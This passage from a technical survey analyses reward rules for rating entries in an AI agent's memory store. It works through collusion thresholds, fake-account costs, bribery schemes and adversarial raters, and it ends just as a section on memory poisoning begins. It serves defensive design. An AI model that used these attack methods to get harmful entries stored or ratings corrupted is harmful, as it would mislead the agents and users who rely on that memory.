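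Correlated agreement can handle this if it uses a separate table of signs for each pair of raters. For a Linux user and a Windows user, "worked" from one and "failed" from the other would then count as a match. But 100 raters form 4,950 pairs, and most pairs have few entries in common. Agarwal and colleagues (2017) reduce the data needed by sorting raters into clusters, according to *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015, later revised). With a Linux cluster and a Windows cluster, the system needs only three tables, one for each cluster and one for pairs drawn from both.

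The gate also needs the clusters, because a fix that works for every Linux user and no Windows user gets 50% approval, and a single decision to keep or delete it will be wrong for half the users.

### When the reward is a badge

Badges and other threshold rewards can favor dishonest rating under peer prediction, including when raters are scored across entries. Suppose two raters test the same two fixes and the system uses each fix as the comparison for the other. In the running example, an honest rater scores 1 about 21% of the time, −1 about 4% of the time, and 0 otherwise. A rater who approves both fixes always scores 0. If the operator suspends anyone with a negative score, raters can avoid suspension by approving everything.

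Zhang and colleagues therefore require a stronger property, stochastically dominant truthfulness. When a rater's peers are honest, honesty must give the rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. Honesty is then best for every rater who prefers higher scores, however the scores are used to set rewards.

Miller and colleagues' lottery for a fixed prize has this property, but for output agreement on 100 fixes, a single lottery makes differences in effort ten times harder to detect against the random variation in scores. Zhang and colleagues' alternative, enforced agreement, sets in advance how many of each answer will count from each rater. Suppose each rater judges nine fixes and the system expects six "worked" and three "failed". If someone reports "worked" nine times, the system changes three of those reports, chosen at random, to "failed" before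 counting matches with the peer.

Everyone ends up with the same number of each answer, so raters can improve their score only by putting the answers on the right fixes. In the running example, a rater who saw six successes and three failures expects 6.6 matches from honest ratings and 5 from approving everything. The changes affect only the score, so the gate can still use the original reports. Zhang and colleagues proved that the rule has the stronger property for two answers, provided that a rater who saw a result is more likely than one who didn't to have a peer who saw it. The proof doesn't extend to three or more answers.

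In a simulation of 50 raters and 500 questions, based on data on how people had judged chemical compounds, enforced agreement with a fixed bonus for high scores produced a given level of effort for less money than the rules that paid in proportion to the score. But enforced agreement doesn't stop people from rating by first letter. If the system expects equal numbers of each answer and the names split evenly, raters who do this will match on every fix.

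### Ranking entries instead of rating them

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks raters to rank several items instead of judging each one separately. A rater earns a point for every pair of items that a peer puts in the same order and loses a point for every pair in the opposite order. If one rater ranks fixes A, B, C and the peer ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each earns 1 point.

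This is output agreement applied to pairs, but it avoids that rule's problem with rare failures. Before testing, each of two fixes is equally likely to be the better one. So a rater who finds that fix A saved more time than fix B will think a peer probably found the same, even if nearly every fix in the store works. Raters also don't need a threshold between "worked" and "failed", so borderline cases can't make them drift towards approving everything.

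Chen and colleagues proved that honest ranking is stochastically dominant if the items look alike beforehand and each rater is more likely to see two items in their true order than in the reverse. Raters may differ in accuracy, but they must share the same true order, so the proof doesn't cover the Linux and Windows example. It also excludes ties, and a rater who sees only "worked" or "failed" will have many. The method therefore suits finer observations, such as the number of minutes a fix saved.

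Raters could still all submit the same fixed ranking and get full marks. Chen and colleagues address this by giving the items different random labels for each rater. They proved that honest ranking by everyone then scores highest among strategies that don't depend on the labels, tied only with everyone reversing their honest ranking. They acknowledge that this fails when raters can rank by some other feature, such as the authors' institutions instead of quality in peer reviews.

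In simulations with 25 raters and 30 items, honest rankings were more likely than random ones to reach any given score. In a dataset of real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the rankings people submitted earned high scores more often than random ones, but didn't have the advantage at every score. Scrambling a person's ranking step by step steadily lowered its average reward.

Rankings give a memory gate less information than ratings do. They suit a store with room for a fixed number of entries, and Chen and colleagues' proof also covers raters who name only their top few. But a ranking of ten broken fixes still puts one of them first, so the gate needs other evidence that the top entry works.

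## Collusion and fake accounts

An equilibrium only rules out gains by a rater who acts alone. Raters who agree on their reports beforehand can all gain, even under a rule that punishes each one for lying alone. Jurca and Faltings worked out which of these coalitions an operator can defeat by changing the payments, and Han and colleagues calculated how many members a coalition needs to profit. Both papers are mainly about colluders who want larger rewards, not those who want a particular fix kept or deleted.

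### Paying for near-agreement

In Jurca and Faltings' plumber example, a customer earns $2.62 for a complaint that matches another customer's report and $1.54 for praise that matches. Honest customers earn about $1.40 on average. If they all agree to complain whatever the plumber does, each earns $2.62 every time, and nobody gains by breaking the agreement.

The weakness comes from comparing each report with only one other. To reward honesty, the system must pay more for a complaint when few of the other customers praise the plumber, and more for praise when a larger number do. With one other customer, "few" can only mean 0 and "a larger number" can only mean 1, so the best-paid report is always the one that matches the other customer's. With three others, the numbers can be 1 and 2, so the system can reward a customer for agreeing with two of them. Jurca and Faltings proved that this requires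 at least four reports in total.

They find the payments by optimisation. Let τ(*r*, *n*) be the payment for report *r* (1 for praise, 0 for a complaint) when *n* of the other customers give praise. The system looks for the payments that cost least on average, with none below zero, subject to

$$\sum_n \Pr(n \mid 1)\,[\tau(1,n)-\tau(0,n)] \ge \Lambda \qquad \sum_n \Pr(n \mid 0)\,[\tau(0,n)-\tau(1,n)] \ge \Lambda$$

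Here Pr(*n* | 1) is the chance that *n* of the others were satisfied, given that this customer was. The first condition makes honest praise worth at least Λ ($1 in the example) more than a false complaint, and the second makes an honest complaint worth at least Λ more than false praise. Because every condition is a sum of payments multiplied by known numbers, this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

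On its own, this programme produces the payments most vulnerable to collusion, because the cheapest payments reward only unanimous reports. With four customers, each earns about $3.27 if all complain, $1.55 if all give praise and nothing otherwise. An honest report costs about $1.15 on average, but customers who agree to complain get $3.27 each.

Jurca and Faltings therefore add conditions. If everyone else gives praise, a complaint must pay slightly more than praise, and the reverse if everyone else complains. Another condition breaks up the equilibrium in which everyone reports the opposite of what they saw. In the plumber example, their formula then gives these payments:

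| | None of the other three gives praise | One does | Two do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint earns | 0 | $12.36 | 0 | a few cents |
| Praise earns | a few cents | 0 | $6.29 | 0 |

An honest report now costs the operator about $1.82. The operator can reduce this to about $1.30 by accepting weaker protection against collusion. Colluders could still all give the same answer, but they would earn slightly less than honest customers do on average.

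The scheme relies on bad plumbers satisfying a few people (15% in the plumber example). In the running example, a broken fix works for nobody, so one honest report of "worked" shows that the fix isn't broken, and a rater's own failure then gives no further information about the other raters' results. A failure only makes it more likely that everyone else's attempt failed too. The system has to pay for that outcome to get honest reports of failure, and raters can then collect the payment by all reporting "failed". No set of payments makes honesty the only equilibrium in the running example.

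### Which coalitions payments can defeat

Whether payments can stop a coalition depends on whether it includes everyone, whether its members can follow different instructions, and whether they can share their earnings.

| | Same instruction for all, no sharing | Different instructions, no sharing | Different instructions, shared earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone colludes | Honesty can be the only equilibrium | Honesty can pay best but is never the only equilibrium | Impossible |
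| Some collude | Honesty was the only equilibrium in every simulated case | Honesty can be the only equilibrium, and often the best choice whatever the others do if at most half collude | Possible even with one honest report, but expensive |

The top-left result needs a qualification because every rule of this kind has an uninformative equilibrium. Jurca and Faltings leave out raters who choose their reports at random because they consider such strategies too complicated to be common, but an AI agent would find them easy to use.

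Collusion is harder to stop when the colluders can follow different instructions. Under the payments in the table above, three customers could agree always to give praise while the fourth always complains. The three each earn $6.29 every time. The fourth earns a few cents but would get nothing for joining in the praise, so the arrangement is stable. Jurca and Faltings respond by paying those few cents for unanimous reports instead. The fourth customer then prefers to give praise as well, and all four end up with a few cents each. Everyone giving the same answer is an equilibrium again, but it pays very little, and a single honest customer is enough to break it.

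A stronger aim is to make honesty the best choice for each colluder whatever the other colluders do. This is impossible if more than half of the raters collude, because the colluders can then offset any set of honest reports with false ones. Jurca and Faltings found suitable payments for the largest coalition within that limit in more than 95% of 5,000 randomly generated problems with up to 25 raters. Protection cost almost nothing when less than a third of the raters colluded, but the cost grew exponentially above that.

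When colluders share their earnings, some can take a loss for the benefit of the rest. Usually the colluders are one person with several accounts. In theory, one honest report from someone else is enough to deter the owner from lying. The number of positive reports from the owner's accounts implies a forecast of the honest report, and the system sets payments so that the accounts' total equals a proper score for that forecast. The system needs to know how many accounts the owner has, but not which ones.

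This guarantees an honest total only if every account has tried the service. Suppose Alice controls three of the four accounts but hired the plumber only once and was disappointed. She thinks the fourth customer has a 39% chance of being satisfied. Three complaints would imply a forecast of about 15%, while two complaints and one positive review would imply about 34%, which is closer to her own estimate. She therefore earns the most by inventing one satisfied customer and a second dissatisfied one. The payments can also be very large. In the simulations, their cost grew exponentially once one person held more than half of the accounts.

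No payments can encourage honest reports if all the raters talk to each other between testing a fix and reporting on it. A rater who knows what the others will report knows what each answer will earn, and the better-paid answer is the same whether the fix worked or failed.

### How many colluders does it take?

Han and colleagues start from ordinary peer prediction and ask how large a coalition must be before its members benefit from lying. In the running example, each of 100 raters gets the average of 99 Brier scores, one for each other rater. The members of a coalition agree before testing to all report "worked".

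An honest rater in an honest crowd averages 0.627. A colluder earns 0.92 when compared with another colluder, but only 0.52 on average when compared with an honest rater. A coalition of *k* therefore profits if

$$\frac{k-1}{99}\times 0.92+\frac{100-k}{99}\times 0.52 \;>\; 0.627$$

This holds when *k* is above 27.4, so the coalition needs 28 members.

More cautious raters might join only if they won't regret it after seeing the result. Those who see the fix work have nothing to regret, because they report honestly and their fellow colluders always agree with them. Those who see it fail would get 0.52 for reporting honestly. If they say "worked" instead, they get 0.92 from each colluder but only 0.20 on average from each honest rater. With 44 other colluders, this averages 44/99 × 0.92 + 55/99 × 0.20 = 0.52, the same as for an honest report, so the coalition needs 45 members.

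Han and colleagues proved that no other plan would let a smaller coalition profit. For the cautious raters, the proof requires a large enough crowd. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of markets for AI agents, suggests stating such results as two limits, one on the coalition's size and one on its total gain. In those terms, coalitions of up to 27 raters cannot gain anything under the Brier rule, provided that members decide before testing and don't share what they saw.

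A coalition of 28 people would be hard to sustain because a member who sees the fix fail expects 0.45 from reporting the failure but only 0.40 from reporting "worked" as agreed. Members stop gaining from breaking the agreement only when the coalition reaches about 35 people. At that size, honest raters who know about the coalition also do better by approving everything, so it can grow without recruiting anyone. Although 28 false approvals out of 100 wouldn't get a broken fix past the gate's majority vote, adding the approvals of everyone who follows the coalition would.

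### Choosing payments that raise the threshold

The 28 comes from two numbers. A rater who saw a failure loses 0.32 by lying when the peer is honest, and a report of "worked" earns 1.20 more when the peer agrees than when the peer disagrees. The coalition therefore profits once colluders make up more than 0.32/1.20, or 27%, of a member's peers. Other reward rules have different ratios, and a coalition may prefer to reject everything instead. The table shows the smallest coalition that profits on average from each plan.

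| Reward rule | Always report "worked" | Always report "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 21 | 61 |
| Peer Truth Serum, fixed estimate | 81 | 21 |
| Brier rule | 28 | 81 |
| Logarithmic rule | 29 | 83 |
| Brier rule, minus 0.4 when the peer reports "worked" | 41 | 41 |

Han and colleagues find the logarithmic rule slightly more robust than the Brier rule. For cautious raters, it raises the threshold from 45 to 47. The last row shows a much bigger improvement. The subtraction still leaves each rater's own incentives unchanged, but colluders influence each other's payments, so approving everything becomes less profitable for them and rejecting everything becomes more profitable. At 0.4, the two thresholds are equal.

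No other payments for the four combinations of reports would raise both thresholds above 41. The limiting share of colluders, 40%, equals the gap between the example's two forecasts, 80% after a success and 40% after a failure. If one rater's result were less predictive of another's and the gap were only 20 points, even the best payments would fail if slightly more than a fifth of the raters colluded.

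Scoring raters across many entries helps against simple forms of collusion. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, raters who always give the same answer earn zero no matter whom they are compared with, so no coalition can profit that way. But a coalition that rates each fix by the first letter of the fix's name profits once it has 37 members.

All these thresholds assume that colluders don't compare results. If they do, two colluders may be enough. Suppose one sees the fix work and the other sees it fail. Together they know that the fix is sound, so both expect 80% of the others to report "worked", and both do best by reporting "worked" too. The payments then reward the rater who saw the fix fail for hiding a real failure. *It Takes Two* describes the same problem and leaves it unsolved.

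### From 28 people to 28 accounts

Sybil accounts are multiple accounts controlled by one party. The formulas count accounts, so a threshold of 28 people is in practice a threshold of 28 accounts. Recruiting 28 people takes trust and secrecy, and any of them may break the agreement or report it to the operator. A single owner of 28 accounts has none of these problems, so the threshold protects against that owner only to the extent that the cost of 28 accounts is a deterrent.

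Fake accounts are often cheap. Many websites confirm new accounts by text message, and vendors sell these confirmations in bulk. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, the average price of a confirmation over a year was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and identity rules are strict. At those prices, 28 confirmations cost $7.28, $2.80 and about $138, respectively. However, when the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked only 21% of the time, though another's worked more than 90% of the time.

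The rewards can easily exceed the price of a fake account. If Brier payments are large enough to cover ten minutes of testing, and a flat amount is added so that nobody loses money, a rater who approves a fix without trying it earns about $15, so the first rating more than covers the price of a 26-cent account.

An owner can also mislead the gate without lying about the result. Suppose the owner of 28 accounts tests the fix once and submits that result from all of them. Each account then averages 0.685, compared with 0.627 for an honest rater and 0.629 for approving everything. The gate counts the one test as 28, so if a sound fix fails only because the owner's machine has an unusual setup, the gate records 28 failures against it.

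### Assigning raters at random

If raters choose which entries to rate, the owner can have all 28 accounts rate the same fix. If the system picks raters at random from a pool of 10,000 accounts, the owner needs to control about 2,670 of them (27%) to expect the same share of raters, which would cost roughly $690 at the American price.

Random assignment also makes it harder for colluders to coordinate if they don't know which of the others have the same entry. Han and colleagues mention random assignment and a short response window, such as 30 seconds, as ways to keep raters from discussing what they saw. A window that short suits image labelling better than testing software fixes, because a ten-minute test leaves plenty of time to send a message. AI agents can exchange results almost instantly. Neither measure stops accounts with the same owner from sharing information.

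Someone who owns several accounts is more likely to get a majority by chance when groups are small. An owner with 10% of the accounts will hold at least two of the three places on an average of 2.8% of entries, or about 280 entries in a store of 10,000. The owner can see which entries these are, collude on them and rate honestly everywhere else. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) describes a similar problem in systems that put accounts into small groups to confirm that each belongs to a different person. In its example, a fake account has about a 10% chance per round of being paired with another fake, and the two then vouch for each other. The attacker can use the profits to create more accounts, which makes such pairings more common.

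Random assignment is also hard to use in a memory store. Users normally rate a fix because they needed it. A randomly chosen rater may not have the error the fix is meant to solve, so the operator would have to pay people or agents to reproduce it. The operator can instead choose at random which other rater to compare each report with, but this doesn't help if one owner controls most of the fix's raters.

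### Checking identities

According to *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), it is effectively impossible to stop one person from having several accounts unless accounts are tied to something in the real world, such as a credit card. For AI agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes giving each human at most one basic credential and linking every agent to the person it acts for. A rating system could then detect that 28 approvals came from one person and either disregard them or count them as one.

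The link to a person is essential because agents have no biometric traits to check. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that methods for proving that someone is a unique human don't work for software that anyone can copy with almost no effort. It suggests that uniqueness might instead rest on a statement from the agent's operator, a deposit or a fingerprint of the underlying model. Model fingerprints seem poorly suited to rating fixes, since thousands of unrelated users may run the same model on different machines and have useful results to report.

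Attackers can also pay to get around identity checks. If a scheme requires people to attend only half of its verification meetings, an attacker can hire one person to keep two accounts active. Even a perfect check would only ensure that the threshold counts people rather than accounts, so it would not stop twenty-eight real users who agree in a chat group to approve everything.

### Making accounts expensive

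Charging a fee for each account may not deter fake accounts either. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, give an example in which all accounts share a prize of 10 equally and each account costs 0.1 to create. If other people hold three accounts, someone with one account makes 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4, and someone with two makes 20/5 − 0.2 = 3.8. Profit peaks at fourteen accounts. To make a second account unprofitable, the fee would have to exceed 1.5, or 15% of the prize.

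Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also study rules that shrink the total reward as more accounts join. Without a fee, two accounts must together earn no more than one would have earned alone, so each account's payment has to halve whenever another joins. This might work with three or four participants, but with 100 raters each would earn almost nothing.

*Manipulating Scrip Systems* gives more reason to think modest fees can deter fake accounts, but it studies communities that trade favours for tokens, where an extra account brings most members little benefit. In peer prediction, each fake account earns its own reward and also raises the rewards of the others by agreeing with them, so a fee that fails to deter the second account won't deter the twenty-eighth. The owner also pays the fee only once and can then use the account to rate for years.

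A refundable deposit can be much larger than a fee, because honest raters get it back. But the operator must prove misconduct to keep the deposit, and identical reports don't prove it when honest raters also agree most of the time. Closing an account achieves little without a deposit at stake. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that owners who can easily create identities can replace the ones they lose.

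Another approach ties influence to money already spent instead of the number of accounts. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates services sold to AI agents by tracing payments outwards from buyers the user already trusts. In one version, a service's rating depends on how much trust can flow to it along these payments, and each link between accounts can carry only a limited amount. If an attacker creates new accounts that pay only each other, no more trust can flow in from outside the attacker's network. *AgentValve* (2026) uses the same kind of limit to control how much money a buyer puts at risk.

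In simulated attacks on ratings for 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20% of everything those buyers had spent. It was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that compares buyers with similar histories. The cost may still be small, because the 66 million payments in the dataset averaged about nine cents. The tested method also needs a record of payments between users, which a memory store that anyone can read and rate for free doesn't have.

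## Raters who gain from what the agent remembers

The reward rules so far assume that raters care only about the reward. That may not be true of a vendor whose package the fix installs, or of that vendor's rivals. Ordinary users can also gain from something other than the reward. *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback* (Jurca and Faltings, 2006) describes a satisfied customer who gives a good plumber a bad review to keep the plumber cheap and available. Similarly, a trading agent has a reason to report that a profitable procedure failed, to keep others from using it.

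### The condition for honesty

Let *m* be the honesty margin, the average reward a rater loses by lying, and let *s* be the number by which the operator multiplies every payment. If the rater gains *G* when the decision goes their way, and a lie has a chance *q* of changing that decision, honesty pays when

$$s \times m > q \times G$$

In the running example, the Brier rule has a margin of 0.32. If a rater expects to gain $100 by lying (so *qG* = 100), the scale has to exceed 100/0.32 = 312.5. At that scale, an unlucky honest rater loses $87.50, so an operator who can't collect fines must add $87.50 to every payment. An honest rating then costs about $283 on average.

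The operator can't tell which raters have an outside gain, so it has to pay everyone at this rate. A rater who approves the fix without testing it then earns $250 on average, which makes fake accounts far more profitable.

### The chance of changing the outcome

How much the vendor expects to gain depends heavily on how many other people rate the fix. If three raters decide by majority, a vendor who saw the fix fail has a 16% chance of casting the deciding vote, so a sale worth $625 gives an expected gain of $100. Paying three raters $283 each costs about $850, more than the sale is worth.

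With 100 raters and an honest crowd, the same vendor's chance of casting the deciding vote is about 1 in 50 billion, so the outside gain hardly matters and even small rewards keep the vendor honest. The chance is much higher for a contested entry. If a fix works for exactly half of the people who try it, a single vote out of 100 decides the outcome about 8% of the time.

Many gates act on far fewer than 100 ratings. Under the index formula described at the start, a single early report of failure was enough to take a good fix out of use, so *q* is close to 1 for a rival who reports first.

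The gain *G* also includes what the vendor will earn while the entry stays in memory. If the vendor earns $1 each time an agent installs its package, a fix that agents retrieve 500 times is worth $500 to it. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) defines a minimum scale for peer scores when agents report and act repeatedly. Its result requires that scoring not affect later incentives, and this may not hold if raters learn from their scores how others voted.

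### Cheaper payments

The Brier rule is an expensive way to create a given margin. Jurca and Faltings instead use the linear programming method described earlier to find the lowest payments that satisfy the honesty condition. In their 2006 plumber example, a customer gains 6% of the job's price from a false complaint and 2% from false praise. Each honest review costs 7% of the job's price with the lowest payments, compared with 19% under the Brier rule. Across 2,000 randomly generated settings, payments based on scoring rules cost two to three times the minimum.

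Jurca and Faltings later gave a formula for the minimum. To offset an expected gain of $100 in the running example, the formula gives payments of $200 for a match on "worked", $300 for a match on "failed" and nothing for a mismatch.

| Payment rule | Average cost of an honest rating |
|---|---|
| Brier rule | $283 |
| Peer Truth Serum | $233 |
| Cheapest payments, compared with one peer | $167 |
| Cheapest payments, compared with three peers | $119 |

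The scheme in the last row pays only when all four raters agree, which makes it especially vulnerable to collusion. If no payment is negative, the cost can't fall below $100, because a rater who lies is paid at least zero and an honest report has to earn at least $100 on average to beat that. All the figures in the table double if the expected gain doubles.

Knowing whether raters gain from approval or from rejection would help a lot. If they could gain only from approval, it would be enough to pay just over $50 for a match on "worked" and $200 for a match on "failed", at an average cost of about $67. But those payments would not deter a rival from reporting that a working fix had failed.

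An operator who doesn't know how much raters would gain from lying can start from the budget instead. With $5 per rating and one peer, the cheapest payments keep raters honest as long as they expect to gain less than $3 from a lie.

### When every rater wants the same outcome

Sometimes all the raters have the same outside gain. *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (2020) considers customers of a web service who get a refund proportional to the share of customers who complain. Without a reward for honesty, everyone does best by complaining, however good the service was.

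A memory store might offer a similar refund for fixes that fail. If each of 100 raters gets $100 times the share of "failed" reports, a rater who reports "failed" raises their own refund by only $1. The Peer Truth Serum has a margin of 0.6 for a rater who saw the fix work, so scaling its rewards by 1.67 makes honesty an equilibrium. The paper proves that the required scale is inversely proportional to the number of raters, so the total cost of the rewards doesn't grow as more raters join.

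But it is still an equilibrium for every rater to complain, and each then receives the full $100. The paper also proves that where this equilibrium exists, no rule can pay raters more for honesty than they get by all complaining, unless the operator spends more than it would by refunding everyone in full.

As with blind approval, a few unidentified raters who are always honest can remove this equilibrium. If 10% are honest and the rest always report "failed", a match on "worked" becomes rare, and the Peer Truth Serum pays 15 for it instead of 1.50. A rater who saw the fix work then does better by saying so, if the scale is at least 4.7. With a smaller honest share, a scale of 5 is enough. This works only if the other raters care about the money and believe that the honest raters exist.

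### Bribes that cost nothing

Someone with a large outside gain can pay the raters a share of it. If the operator uses the Brier rule with a scale of 19, enough to cover ten minutes of testing, a rater who hides a failure loses about $6 when the peers are honest. A vendor could therefore buy 51 approvals for about $310.

A bribe that depends on the result can be even cheaper. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe devised by Andrew Miller for systems that reward people for voting with the majority. If the reward *P* is $1, the vendor promises $1.01 (*P* plus a small amount, epsilon) to everyone who approves the broken fix, but only if the majority rejects it.

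| | Majority reports "failed" | Majority reports "worked" |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports "failed" | $1.00 | $0 |
| Rater reports "worked", no bribe | $0 | $1.00 |
| Rater reports "worked", with bribe | $1.01 | $1.00 |

With the bribe, raters earn more by approving, whatever the majority does. If all raters choose the higher payment, the majority approves and the vendor owes nothing. Raters can accept the bribe even if they are sure the attack will fail, because the vendor bears that risk. But they must believe the vendor would pay, so the vendor needs a good reputation, a trusted intermediary or a blockchain program that pays automatically.

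The same trick works against peer prediction if the vendor promises to pay whenever the rater's peer reports "failed". Under the Brier rule, approving earns −0.28 in that case and rejecting earns 0.68, so the promised payment has to exceed 0.96. That is about $18 if rewards are scaled by 19, or $300 if they are scaled by 312.5. With higher rewards the vendor must promise more, but the vendor still pays nothing if the bribe succeeds.

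One of several defences Buterin considers is to let a second vote decide who was right in the first, a third decide who was right in the second, and so on. This is meant to force a briber to corrupt every later round, but openly buying one distant round may be enough, because raters who expect that round to favour the briber have a reason to side with the briber in every earlier round.

Paul Sztorc proposed another defence, in which each voter puts down a deposit and those in the minority lose more of theirs the closer the vote is. The bribe then has to exceed the deposit. If 100 raters each put down $1,000, the vendor must convince them that it could pay out nearly $50,000. This would deter poorer attackers, but few people would deposit $1,000 to rate a software fix.

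Raters could also try to exploit the briber by splitting their ratings. If 55 report the failure and 45 approve the fix, the majority is right and the 45 collect their bribes. But each of the 55 could earn a cent more by approving, and once six of them switch, the bad fix wins and nobody gets a bribe. Hiding individual ratings might work better, because the vendor has to know who approved the fix to pay the bribes, although raters could still show the vendor proof of their reports.

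Users may have their own reasons to want an accurate memory, but these give limited protection against bribery. In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman (2023) shows that bribing the miners who maintain a blockchain can take less money than an earlier estimate, which assumed that a briber must compensate miners for what they would lose if the attack succeeded. The bribe can be smaller because one miner's choice barely changes the chance of success. Likewise, a user who would lose $100 if the agent kept a broken fix has little reason to refuse a $1 bribe if 99 other people are voting. With more raters, each rater's outside gain matters less, but each vote is also cheaper to buy.

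It is uncertain how often such bribes would succeed. Buterin points out that the same argument applies to Bitcoin, which had survived anyway, perhaps because enough miners were altruistic to make success doubtful. In a follow-up post, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) notes that many such systems resist attackers up to a certain size, but that an attack by anyone large enough to succeed costs nothing.

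### Raters who ignore the reward

A rater is in effect adversarial if they gain more from lying than the operator can offer them for honesty. Several results concern whether the other raters still have a reason to be honest when some will lie whatever the reward.

Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, divide the crowd into strategic raters, who want the largest reward, and adversarial raters, who make up a share α. The adversaries see their own test results, agree on a plan and report whatever they like. Whatever they do, the reward rule must satisfy three conditions for the strategic raters:

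1. If the others are honest, no strategic rater can gain more than a small amount ε by lying.
2. No other set of strategies pays a strategic rater more than ε above what honesty pays.
3. Honesty pays strictly more than reporting without regard to the test results.

Their simplest rule pays each rater a measure of how closely their reports are related to those of a random peer:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y}\left|\,p(x,y)-p(x)\,p(y)\,\right|$$

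The symbols mean the same as in the mutual information formula. Honest raters in the running example earn 0.178, as they do under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and blind approval again earns nothing. A rater meets an adversarial peer with probability of about α, and that peer can distort the payment. The resulting error ε is about 4α, however many fixes the raters test. With 5 adversaries among 100 raters, the error is about 0.2, more than the entire honest reward. The guarantee is useful in this example only if there are at most 4 adversaries.

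A second version removes most of this error by collecting each peer's reports into a batch, paired with the rater's own reports on the same fixes. Batches from honest peers follow the same pattern, and adversaries can corrupt only their own batches. A learning algorithm can therefore estimate the honest pattern, and its error shrinks towards zero as the batches grow.

The proof allows at most one adversary in 900 raters. This limit comes from the learning algorithm, and a better algorithm would raise it. The rule also needs a lot of data, because every rater tests the same fixes and there must be at least as many fixes as other raters. Schoenebeck and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of data by scoring only a small random sample of raters and paying the rest nothing.

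Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, obtain a much higher limit under different assumptions. They want people to contribute honest versions of classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) they have each trained on private data. The system scores a classifier by its correlated agreement with one from a randomly chosen participant. Rating a fix as good or bad is a similar task, with the rater in place of the classifier.

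Let *a* be the chance that an honest participant rejects a good item and *b* the chance that they approve a bad one. Then 1 − *a* − *b* measures how informative their reports are. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who always reports the opposite of the truth. If errors are independent, a participant's average score against a peer equals their score against the truth multiplied by the peer's value of 1 − *a* − *b*. Honesty therefore remains best as long as the average of 1 − *a* − *b* over all peers is positive.

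The most damaging adversaries reverse the best available judgement. If *a*\* and *b*\* are the error rates of that judgement, honesty survives when the adversarial share γ satisfies

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} > \frac{1-a^*-b^*}{1-a-b}$$

If honest participants are as accurate as the best available judgement, this allows any share of adversaries below 50%. In the running example, honest raters reject a sound fix 20% of the time and never approve a broken one, so their number is 0.8. Adversaries who pool dozens of test results can tell almost exactly which fixes are sound and reverse the answers, so their number is close to −1. The limit on the share of adversaries is then about 44%.

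Liu and Wei also ran simulations with two image classifiers in which 30% of participants were adversarial. On handwritten digits, where both classifiers were more than 99% accurate, a participant's score fell as it misreported more. On a harder set of photographs, where they were 62% and 77% accurate, scores still tended to fall but fluctuated more.

*It Takes Two* gives a limit that works when raters judge only one item. Its payments must leave an honest rater at least δ better off than not taking part, after the cost of testing, and must leave anyone who lies or doesn't test at least δ worse off. If all payments lie between −*N* and *N*, one malicious rater out of *n* can change another's expected reward by at most 2*N*/(*n* − 1). The incentives therefore survive up to

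$$\frac{\delta}{2N}(n-1)$$

malicious raters. The same limit covers malicious and colluding raters together, if the colluders don't share their test results.

To tolerate as many malicious raters as possible, the operator should look for payments with a large δ and a small *N*. In the running example, the best ratio of δ to *N* is 1/11 even if testing is free, which allows 4 malicious raters out of 100. Errors in the operator's prior use up the same safety margin, and if they use up half of it, the limit falls to 2.

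| Result | Adversaries allowed | Guarantee for the other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Schoenebeck and colleagues, simple rule | 4 in 100 in the running example | Honesty pays nearly the most, with an error that grows with the adversarial share |
| Schoenebeck and colleagues, learning rule | 1 in 900 | The same, with an error that shrinks as raters test more fixes |
| Liu and Wei | 44 in 100 in the running example | Honesty is best if the other non-adversarial raters are honest |
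| *It Takes Two* | 4 in 100 in the running example | Honest raters gain, while those who lie or don't test lose |

The limits differ so much partly because the papers guarantee different things. Liu and Wei require only that honesty beats lying when the other non-adversarial raters are honest. Schoenebeck and colleagues also rule out dishonest plans that pay better than honesty, and *It Takes Two* requires untested ratings to lose money.

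### Honest raters and a wrong decision

All four guarantees concern the rewards of raters who respond to incentives. They don't ensure that the gate keeps or discards the right entries. In the majority vote described at the start, about 38 adversaries out of 100 were enough to get a sound fix discarded. That number is within Liu and Wei's limit, so the other raters still do best by being honest.

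Even 4 adversaries among 100 raters can change the result if the approval threshold is high. If a fix needs 78% approval, a sound one normally passes with about 80 approvals. When 4 of the raters always reject it, the average falls to 76.8 approvals, just below the threshold.

The limits also apply to the crowd as a whole, while an attacker may care about only one entry. Two adversaries among 2,000 raters are within even the 1-in-900 limit, but if both rate the same new fix and only one other person does, they decide whether the agent remembers it. They can rate every other fix honestly, which barely disturbs the reward rule and earns them money.

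A third version of Schoenebeck and colleagues' rule comes closest to protecting the decision. It assumes that each fix has a true quality and that raters' errors are independent given that quality. The system uses some reports to estimate how raters respond to good and bad fixes, then uses other reports to infer the quality of each remaining fix. With enough raters and fixes, these inferences are very likely to be right, so a gate could act on them directly. But the proof allows at most one adversary in 2,700 raters, and it needs many raters for every fix. *It Takes Two* leaves the rule for accepting or rejecting an item to future work.

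## Memory poisoning and the attacks that ratings can and cannot stop

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false or harmful entry stored so that it affects the agent's later behaviour. The reward rules described so far assume that several people try each entry and can see whether it is bad, but many poisoning attacks break one or both of these assumptions. Whether honest ratings would help depends on how the attack gets past the rating gate.

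| | What the attacker does | What honest raters report | What a better reward rule could change |
|---|---|---|---|
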